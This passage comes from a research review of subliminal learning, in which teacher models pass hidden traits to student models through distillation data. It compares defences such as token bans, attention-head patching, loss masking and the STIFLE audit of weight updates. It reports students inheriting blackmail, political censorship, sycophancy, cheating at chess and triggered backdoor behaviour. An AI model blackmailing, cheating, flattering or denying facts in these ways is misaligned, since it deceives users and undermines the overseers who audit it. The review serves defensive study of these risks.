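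In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) reproduced much of this with public models from different families. Training a Nemotron student on answers from a Gemma model that blackmailed almost every time in the same kind of test raised the student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts, out of 20,000, left the rate at 26%, but rewriting the answers to those prompts with a Qwen model lowered it to 8.7%. Blackmail did not transfer to a smaller Qwen student, so inheritance also depends on the student.

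Distress also passed from a Gemma model to a Qwen model. After a filter discarded 1,011 answers with any trace of negative emotion, the student's average distress score was 0.68 out of 10. A stricter filter that discarded nearly twice as many lowered it only to 0.63. Conmy considered whether the student identified itself as Gemma and was reproducing behaviour it associated with that model. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from calling itself Gemma, but its distress was just as high.

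In the most striking case, political censorship passed from a Qwen model to a Llama model. After training on Qwen's answers, Llama denied about 35% of documented facts on subjects sensitive in China, compared with about 1% before. Only four of the 20,000 training answers touched on such subjects, and removing them made no real difference. When Conmy added 660 questions about China with Qwen's answers, the rate rose to 48%. When the answers to those questions came from a more honest model instead, it fell to about 5%. A small amount of well-chosen data can therefore override the inherited behaviour, but nobody yet knows which of the ordinary answers passed it on.

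## Banning tokens compared with patching the circuit that writes them

Deleting suspicious answers from a teacher's data often fails to stop a trait from reaching the student. A developer could instead intervene while the teacher writes, by banning the tokens that show the trait or altering the activations that produce them. Kim and Choi (2026) tried both in *A balloon effect*. After most bans, the trait appeared in another part of the output. Altering a few attention heads roughly halved how much of the trait a student learned, but the widest ban on ordinary number lists reduced it even more.

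### Banning one character at a time

Kim and Choi used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B as teachers, with system prompts such as "You love ravens". They tested 16 traits, eight of them preferences for rare animals and eight emotions. The control was the same model told only that it was a helpful assistant. The teachers continued lists in six formats that contain no words: three-digit numbers, punctuation marks, mathematical operators, hexadecimal digits, DNA letters and short lines of code. This gave 192 cells, each a combination of model, trait and format.

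In each cell, the researchers looked for the character that the teacher overproduced most at a particular position, relative to the control. The excess had to appear in two separate sets of 12,288 answers and exceed a threshold of twice the largest difference they typically saw between neutral prompts. They then banned that character at that position, had both models write new lists, and searched again. For example, a teacher with a preference for slugs wrote 8 slightly too often as the second digit. After they banned this, it overproduced 3 as the third digit, and after the next ban, 8 as the third digit. Nothing crossed the threshold after that.

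Before any ban, 131 of the 192 cells had an overproduced character. After the first ban, a new overproduced character appeared in 102 of them. Kim and Choi call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. The 24 runs that compared neutral prompts had no overproduced characters.

Some of the new differences between the teacher and the control arise because banning a token rescales the probabilities of the others. Suppose the trait teacher writes 8 with a probability of 30% and 3 with a probability of 14%, while the control writes them with probabilities of 20% and 12%. Banning 8 raises the probability of a 3 to 14/70, or 20%, for the teacher and 12/80, or 15%, for the control. The gap grows from two points to five although neither model has changed. Rescaling accounted for 56% of the size of the newly opened differences in number lists, but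 only 12% to 13% in DNA and hexadecimal lists. A ban also changes the text that follows, which can create further differences.

The early steps were also mostly tendencies that all the traits shared, so the 102 cells do not show that 102 traits survived a ban. Kim and Choi therefore applied each of six bans to eight Qwen teachers, each with a different favourite animal. In 45 of the 48 cases, compared with six expected by chance, a teacher's pattern of excess characters in one half of the data best matched its own pattern in the other half. This is much better evidence that the outputs still carried the particular trait. However, a new character specific to one trait crossed the threshold in only 17 of 32 cases with number lists and one of 16 with hexadecimal.

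In a harsher test, the researchers banned every digit from the number lists. The snail teacher then wrote "Snail" repeatedly. When they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned "sna", it wrote "snill" and "snoo". No developer would keep such lists, so this test shows where a trait can appear but provides little evidence about practical filtering.

### Finding the circuit

Kim and Choi used activation patching, much as Haseeb and Tahir had with misaligned models, to find the parts of the teacher that carry the trait. They replaced components' outputs with those from the neutral teacher on the same text and checked whether the signs of the trait weakened. They chose components on one set of traits or prompts and tested them on another.

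In Qwen, eight heads in the middle layers write information about the trait into the positions of the user's question. Sixteen "relay" heads (1.4% of all heads), operating at the commas and spaces of the list, read the information from those positions. Eight "identity" heads, four of which are also relay heads, read the trait word directly from the system prompt. Neurons in the last layers then turn the result into digits.

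The digits partly reflect the animal's size and speed. Teachers with a preference for lions or elephants wrote more large numbers, and those with a preference for mice or snails wrote more small ones. Across 28 animals, the balance between large and small numbers had a correlation of 0.50 with the logarithm of body weight. When Kim and Choi held the activations at neutral values along directions for size and speed, the spread between animals halved. Doing the same along two random directions had no such effect. They also traced the size signal to individual neurons. Fixing 64 late MLP neurons at the commas and spaces removed 94% of the difference between a prompt about something huge and one about something tiny.

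Patching the relay heads while the teacher wrote stopped all four of the long number chains tested. Patching the heads and banning digits together cut the share of answers containing the raven's name from 9.2% to 1.3%. However, 95% to 96% of the difference between two traits remained. A chain ends once no single character crosses the threshold, so a trait spread thinly over many characters can survive.

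### What the students learned

For one pair of traits, ravens and snails, Kim and Choi trained Qwen students on the teachers' number lists. In the patching experiments, the teachers wrote lists with no banned tokens. Patching changes the teacher's activations while it writes but not its weights. The student then trains as usual on the slightly different lists that result. The researchers measured transfer as the difference between the raven and snail students in log p(raven) − log p(snail), averaged over 35 datasets.

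| Change while the teacher writes | Transfer | Share of the unchanged value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0170 | 100% |
| 20 random late heads patched | 0.0176 | 104% |
| 16 relay heads patched | 0.0098 | 58% |
| 8 identity heads patched | 0.0120 | 71% |
| Relay and identity heads patched (20) | 0.0087 | 51% |
| 4 characters banned at set positions | 0.0108 | 64% |
| 14 characters banned at set positions | 0.0044 | 26% |

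The random heads came from the same layers, so the result depends on which heads the researchers patched. Relative to that control, patching both groups lowered transfer by 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 87%. The wider ban lowered it by 74%, with an interval from 42% to 106%. These intervals overlap too much to rank the two methods, but the results don't support the view that banning visible features cannot stop a trait from transferring.

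The visible traces poorly predicted what the student would learn. Under the wider ban, the difference between the two teachers' character frequencies was still 81% of its original size, although transfer had fallen to about a quarter of its original value. Making the teachers' average first digits equal removed the bias towards large or small numbers, but transfer remained at 104% of its original value.

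All these effects are tiny in absolute terms. A transfer of 0.017 means that the ratio of p(raven) to p(snail) was 1.7% higher in the raven student than in the snail student, a far smaller shift than in the owl experiment. Kim and Choi trained all the weights and used plain gradient descent, and Blank and colleagues had found no subliminal learning under either of those conditions. It is therefore unknown whether patching these heads would halve a strong preference, although removing a direction from the teacher's activations, as Blank and colleagues did, worked on larger effects.

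### Masking the tokens where teachers diverge

A developer can also leave the teacher's text unchanged and exclude certain tokens from the student's loss. The student still receives these tokens as input but does not learn to predict them. Unlike a ban, this masking cannot shift the trait into other tokens, because the teacher has already written the text.

Schrodi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared teachers with different traits on the same text to find divergence tokens, the rare positions where the teachers would choose different next tokens. Masking these tokens removed most of the transfer, according to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Kim and Choi found a similar effect with ravens and snails. Masking the 12% of tokens where the teachers differed most left 14% of the transfer, while training on those tokens alone produced 117%. Their result is secure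 only for that pair and format, because results for a second pair were too noisy to judge and a repeat with operator lists left 87% of the transfer.

Masking works less well on ordinary answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when pursuing a goal, and another to avoid them. Both versions answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, mostly in science, and student models learned from their correct answers. When tested later, students of the cautious teacher avoided harm more often than students of the other, by 23.5 percentage points for a Granite student and 27.7 for a Qwen2.5 student.

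Masking the divergence tokens, about 2% of the text, cut these gaps to 9.5 and 19.6 points. Masking the same number of random tokens left them at 26.1 and 27.1. Accuracy on new questions did not change significantly. Divergence tokens therefore carried a disproportionate share of the trait, but far from all of it. Having another model rewrite the answers did not eliminate the gap. The students had different base models from the teacher, so the mechanism may differ from the one in number lists.

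### Traits that depend on one token

Kim and Choi also made teachers by fine-tuning models on answers such as "My favorite animal is the raven". These teachers behaved differently from those with a system prompt. No character crossed the threshold in any of the 144 cells tested. When the researchers banned digits, the teachers wrote the animals' names. When they banned the names too, the teachers wrote other words with the same first token, such as "quinoa" and "queso" from the quoll teacher. After banning that first token, the researchers found no further trace.

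Fine-tuning had made the first token of the name more likely almost everywhere. The researchers did locate part of this increase in the output weights of the last six layers. Restoring those weights to their original values removed 39% to 71% of the increase, while doing the same in middle layers removed only 1% to 3%. Kim and Choi looked for remaining traces only in the teachers' output, so it is unclear whether banning the token would also protect a student.

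In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) found a case where editing a single row of weights was enough. The teacher had learned to favour one token, such as "seven". A student with the same base model learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text, with "seven" left out of the loss. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability of "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

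The preference had passed through related tokens. Each token's score is w·h, where h is the final activation and w is the token's row in the output matrix. The rows for "eight" and "nine" are similar to the row for "seven", so training that moves h towards them also raises the score of "seven". Madl replaced the row w with

w′ = w − Pw,

where P projects onto the subspace spanned by the rows of the most similar tokens. Moving h within that subspace no longer affects the score.

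This edit cut the probability of "seven" to below 0.001. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension had no effect. Perplexity did not change, and students trained directly on the token still preferred it as much as before, so the edit had not simply disabled "seven". Masking the 100 most similar tokens during training also lowered the probability, from 0.49 to 0.03, while masking 100 random tokens of similar frequency had no effect. This transfer even occurred between independently trained models that used the same tokens, apparently because such models learn similar relations between their output rows.

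The result leaves most of what happens in number lists unexplained. When Madl used number lists to pass on a preference for a digit, the digit's probability rose only to 0.017. The edit removed this effect, but Madl does not claim that preferences pass mainly through output rows.

Sycophancy had no comparable weak point, such as a single token to ban or a single row of the output matrix to edit. A Gemma student still acquired 63% of its teacher's sycophancy when words of agreement and correction were masked, and 59% when similar tokens were masked too. Madl then swapped parts between the student and its base model. The behaviour persisted when the student's internal layers were combined with the base model's output matrix, but it did not appear when the base model's internal layers were combined with the student's output matrix.

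### What a developer needs to know

Two other defences act on the student's training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, penalised movement along a direction associated with a known trait, which cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, used a penalty that requires no knowledge of the trait. Early in training, it keeps the student's predictions close to the base model's, and then it gradually relaxes. With number lists, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of the teacher's favourite animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. With maths solutions, it cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, and on average the students kept nearly all of their improvement in maths, although a Llama model lost 7.3 points of it.

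| Method | What it changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Banning characters | The teacher's output | Control over the teacher's writing, and a teacher without the trait for comparison |
| Masking divergence tokens | The student's loss | The predictions of the teacher and of one with a different trait or none |
| Patching heads | The teacher's activations | The right heads, and a version of the teacher without the trait |
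| Editing an output row | The student's weights | The token that the trait favours |
| Penalising one direction | The student's training | Prompts that bring out the trait |
| Penalising early change | The student's training | The base model |

Bans and row edits suit traits that mainly make one token more likely. The developer may not need to know the token in advance. When Madl compared students with others trained without the trait, the favoured token was among the five most unusually likely tokens in all 32 cases. Traits that affect many tokens need masking, patching or a wide ban. The developer also has to test a student in these cases, because the teacher's output does not reliably show how much of the trait will transfer. Token-based methods are a poor choice for conditional behaviours such as sycophancy. Penalising early change is the most natural method to try for these, though Yanagisawa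 and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences and answering in French.

Choosing which tokens to ban by comparison and patching with neutral activations both require a version of the teacher without the trait. If that version is equally capable, the developer could use it to write the data instead. When the trait comes from a system prompt, the developer only has to delete the prompt. The two methods are therefore most useful when the available trait-free version lacks a skill that the developer wants the student to learn.

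## Finding and removing an unknown inherited trait from weight updates

Most defences against inherited traits, such as patching a teacher's attention heads, work only if the trait is known. The LessWrong post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes the same weakness in early work on mitigation. Madl likewise concluded that nobody can block a behaviour carried by the student's internal layers, such as sycophancy, without knowing what it is. But an auditor who suspects that a teacher has passed on a trait usually doesn't know which one.

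In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (October 2026) propose STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles) for this situation. One teacher model generates several datasets, each for a different task. The auditor fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset and compares the weight updates. If the teacher's trait affects all of its output, the trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills the copies learn should vary with the task.

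### Dividing the mean by the variance

Let Δ₁ to Δₘ be the updates, each written as one long vector, and let Δ̄ be their mean. For any direction v of length one, the inner product Δⱼ·v measures how far update j goes along v. These m numbers have a mean and a variance, and the inconsistency of the direction is

ρ(v) = variance / mean².

Dividing by the squared mean removes the effect of size, so a small but steady change is more consistent than a large but erratic one. The scatter matrix S is the average of (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ over all the updates. It contains the variance along every direction, because vᵀSv is the variance along v. The estimated trait direction is

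û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|.

If the trait and the capabilities vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides the mean of each by its variance.

Suppose the updates have only two parts, at right angles to each other. The trait has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, so its inconsistency is 0.01. A useful capability has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.25, so its inconsistency is 0.25. The mean update is (1, 3), and the capability accounts for 90% of its squared length. Dividing each mean by its variance gives about (100, 1.33), and the capability then accounts for only about 0.02% of the squared length.

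Egan and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the share of û's squared length that lies outside the trait's direction is at most the squared ratio of the trait's inconsistency to the capability's, plus a small error. In the example, this bound is (0.01/0.25)², or 0.16%. The actual share is one-ninth of that because the capability's mean is three times the trait's. At a given inconsistency, variance grows with the square of the mean, so dividing by the variance shrinks large capabilities most. The theorem covers cases where the capability contributes at least as much to the mean update as the trait. If the trait is much larger, the plain mean already points mostly towards it.

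To remove the trait from an update Δ, the auditor replaces it with

Δ − α(Δ·û)û,

where α = 1 removes everything along û. In the example, this turns the average update (1, 3) into about (−0.04, 2.99), so the trait almost disappears and the capability survives. Projecting out the plain mean would have reduced the average update to zero.

### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that the trait has the same sign in every update and is spread much more evenly across updates than any capability that several tasks share. Egan and colleagues base this on the one-step result that training on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. That result supports the claim about sign but not the one about evenness, because how far the student moves depends on the data.

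Experiments give some reason to think that transfer is uneven. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the number lists affected transfer much more than the training seed. In Egan and colleagues' own experiments, a preference for giraffes passed strongly through lists of people's names but not through news summaries. Behaviour is only an indirect sign of what is in the weights, and Egan and colleagues do not report the inconsistency itself.

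They reply that a trait that enters the weights unevenly is less dangerous, because students do not inherit it reliably. This is true of a trait that is weak everywhere, but not of one concentrated in a single dataset. Suppose one of nine updates contains the trait with strength 9 and the others do not contain it. The mean is still 1, but the variance is 8. With the capability from the earlier example, û would lie 99% off the trait, even though one student had received it at nine times the average strength. Short audits may also miss a trait. Blank and colleagues found that a Qwen student did not acquire a preference for peacocks after two passes through the data, but did after ten.

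The second assumption is that the strength of the trait does not correlate with any capability across the datasets. It could fail if the trait were useful for the tasks, which Egan and colleagues consider unlikely for preferences, personas, sycophancy or misalignment. They add that the correlation would have to hold across the whole collection, so varying the datasets makes failure less likely.

In the worked example, correlation between the trait and the capability has little effect on û by itself. With a correlation of 0.9 and the same variances as before, û would still lie only about 0.3% off the trait. The method fails when the strengths of the two are proportional. If the trait were always a third as strong as the capability, every update would lie along (1, 3), and comparing the updates could not separate the two.

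Some dispositions may come close to this. Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy shares many of its selected weights with legitimate updating, so conversations that teach a student to accept corrections might also teach it sycophancy. Cheating is another candidate. In Dubiński and colleagues' chess experiment, the student models won 43.2% of their games, which they could do only by cheating. Those students had learned from number lists, where cheating doesn't help, so STIFLE might still have found the trait. It would be harder to find if the datasets came from coding tasks in which the teacher cheated to pass the tests.

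A trait that appears only after a trigger might still be found. The first assumption concerns how evenly the trait enters the weights, so a backdoor that changed every update in the same way would satisfy it, however rarely the student showed the trait. Egan and colleagues leave this case to future work. In practice the signal might be too weak. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on the tokens its teacher chose, it first answered in French after a female name only after about 3.4 million examples, while Egan and colleagues used at most 10,000 per dataset. The auditor would also have to recognise the direction without knowing the trigger. The argument that harmful traits appear in many contexts does not apply here, because a backdoor appears only when triggered.

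Under the third assumption, the task-specific parts of the updates point in unrelated directions and cancel in the mean, though only partly with nine datasets. The mean of nine unrelated vectors of equal length is about a third as long as each vector, so what remains could still be larger than a small trait's contribution. More datasets would help, but each requires another fine-tuning run.

### Nine animals and ten tasks

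Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where system prompts gave the teacher one of nine favourite animals. Three of the ten tasks came from the original study of subliminal learning: number lists, code and maths problems. In the seven new tasks, the teacher continued lists of people's names, colours, musical instruments, minerals or chemical elements, answered common-sense questions, or summarised news stories.

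Answers to some of these tasks could reveal the trait openly, so GPT-4.1 screened them for any reference to the animal. It rejected more than three quarters of the correctly formatted name lists from the teacher that loved lions, often because of names such as Lionel and Leo. The team then trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on each dataset and asked each student for its favourite animal using 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each.

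Every task passed on at least some of the nine preferences, and name lists passed on all nine strongly. After training on summaries from the teacher with a preference for whales, the student named the whale almost every time. Students trained on step-by-step reasoning showed little preference until the test questions also asked for reasoning, which fits the finding by Nief and colleagues that the effect depends on familiar context.

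To test removal, the team held out one task at a time, computed û from the other nine adapters, and used it to edit the held-out task's adapter. They report that for every task with a performance score, some value of α up to 1 removed the learned preference while maintaining performance. This is good evidence that the direction carries over to a task that wasn't used to compute it.

For the list tasks, the performance scores measured only how often the student's lists had the right format and vocabulary. The scores for the reasoning tasks measured accuracy on more than 1,200 questions each, and those for the summaries measured word overlap with a reference. Code had no score, and none of the measures covered general knowledge or other abilities.

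The experiments also do not show that S⁻¹ was necessary. Mineral lists and maths problems may share so few skills that the plain mean already points largely towards the trait. Editing the same adapters with the plain mean and with a random direction would have tested this.

All the traits were animal preferences from a system prompt, and all the students used the same base model and LoRA rank. Since transfer depends heavily on the rank, it is unclear how well STIFLE would work in other training runs.

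### Naming the trait by amplifying it

The auditor still has to know what the trait is to remove it this way, because they choose α by testing for it. Egan and colleagues therefore suggest identifying the trait first, by raising α far above 1 and watching how the model changes. They added 20 questions about disliked animals and 20 unrelated ones, such as "What is the capital of France?"

The edit suppressed the preference up to about α = 1. Between 1 and 5, the preference came back and task performance fell sharply. Between 5 and 8, the model stopped giving one-word answers and mentioned the animal even in reply to unrelated questions. An auditor who had never thought of testing for owls could notice the preference in answers about geography or arithmetic. Above 8, the model produced incoherent text.

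The return of the preference is odd because at α = 10 the formula leaves −9 times the original component, which might be expected to make the model avoid the animal. A likely explanation is that the edit acted on LoRA's two matrices, A and B, before the model multiplied them. The vectors had about 20 million entries, the number in A and B at rank 8 in this model, while the multiplied updates would have about 6.5 billion. If the edit reverses the trait's part of both matrices, the two minus signs cancel in the product BA. That part of the product would return to its original strength at α = 2 and be 81 times as strong at α = 10.

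If this is right, the experiment also differs from the theory. The proof finds a direction in the space of the vectors it is given, but removing that direction from A and B is not the same as removing a direction from the model's weights. The difference may not matter much for small edits, since suppression worked up to α = 1.

A favourite animal is easy to recognise because the model only has to name it, but a tendency to blackmail or to doubt the date might not show in short answers to simple questions. By the time the animal appeared in unrelated answers, the model was also performing its tasks badly, so a subtler trait could be hard to distinguish from general damage.

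### A direction appears with or without a trait

Egan and colleagues describe STIFLE as a screening procedure and acknowledge that the estimator always returns some direction. It does so partly because nine independent updates with 20 million entries always have a direction along which they agree exactly. For example, no two of the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are nonzero in the same position, yet all three go equally far along (1, 1, 1). Perfect agreement among the updates used to compute û is therefore no evidence of a trait, and the held-out task is the better test.

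Because the variance along such a direction is zero, the team had to add a constant to the variance in every direction before inverting S. In the worked example, û would be 0.07% off the trait with a constant of 0.01 and 47% off with a constant of 1. The team does not give the value it used, so it is hard to judge how sensitive the results are to the constant.

Updates can also agree for reasons other than the teacher. Khilar's backdoor scans showed that unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model amplify many of the same directions. LoRA's A matrix starts from random numbers, and if every run started from the same ones and the analysis did not subtract them, they would look like a very consistent trait.

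The rate of false discoveries is unknown without a control. A natural one is to apply STIFLE to students of a teacher with no trait. Egan and colleagues had already trained such students to check that the preferences were real. Amplifying the direction found in those students' updates would show whether the model starts talking about some animal or topic anyway.

### Other ways to find or block an unknown trait

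Yanagisawa and colleagues tested a penalty on early change that needs only the base model, so Egan and colleagues are wrong to write that all existing defences require knowing the trait. The penalty reduces transfer but does not reveal what the teacher was passing on.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues identified traits from a single student's LoRA update. They first computed a direction τ for each candidate word from the base model's activations on phrases ending in that word. Their "weight lens" then gives the word the score

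s = Σ |τᵀΔW|²,

where the sum covers the matrices that write each layer's results into the activations. A high score means that the update can write strongly along the word's direction. WeightWatch examines the same matrices, but it starts from their singular vectors and needs conversations to interpret them.

The students had learned from number lists written by teachers with a favourite animal or colour. Out of 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the right one first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the cat students, it ranked "kitten" first. The lens ranks some word first even for a student with no trait, just as STIFLE always returns a direction, so the team also compared the scores with those of ten students from a neutral teacher. This comparison perfectly separated the neutral students from 54 students with a trait.

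The lens worked less well when the teacher hated something. For all 19 students of such teachers, the hated animal or colour was missing from the top ten words, and the highest-ranked words included "coward" and "stressful". Using a modified score and removing the direction of each top word before looking for the next revealed the hated thing within 20 words for ten of the 19. The lens also depends on its list of candidates, and many dispositions have no obvious one-word name. Still, applying it to the change that STIFLE's edit makes might identify a trait without making the model incoherent.

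An auditor who has the training data can search that instead. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts kept the base model fixed and replaced its system prompt with 128 input vectors, which they trained until the model predicted the teacher's number lists well. They then asked the model to put its "system prompt" into words. To make the answers more reliable, they built each prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predicted the lists. Of the 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the teacher's favourite animal, while seven standard prompt-search methods without this verbal step never recovered it.

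The search sometimes identified the trait even when the student had not acquired it. This could be a false alarm for an already trained student, but it is still a useful warning about the data, because some models that had shown no subliminal learning began to acquire preferences when the team changed how it trained them. The approach suits traits that a prompt can produce. It would probably miss a skill such as predicting the random network in *Beyond Owls*, which no tested prompt could reproduce.

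Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, also try to remove unknown traits, but make the opposite assumption about what the datasets share. They assume that datasets from independent sources all teach the skill the developer wants but have different unwanted side effects. They fine-tune one model on each source and have the models write new training answers together. In the simplest version, each token gets the lowest probability any model assigns to it, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A token that only one model favours therefore gains little probability. They then train a fresh student on the answers.

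In one test, data from both sources trained a model to end its answers with a joke. One source also contained number lists from a teacher model with a preference for pandas, and the other contained number lists from one with a preference for eagles. The consensus method suppressed the animal preferences and kept the jokes.

Either method could give the wrong result on the other's data. STIFLE might identify the habit of telling jokes as the inherited trait, because every source teaches it. Consensus among students of a single owl-loving teacher would preserve the love of owls, because all the students learned it. A developer who does not know the trait therefore still has to know where the data came from.
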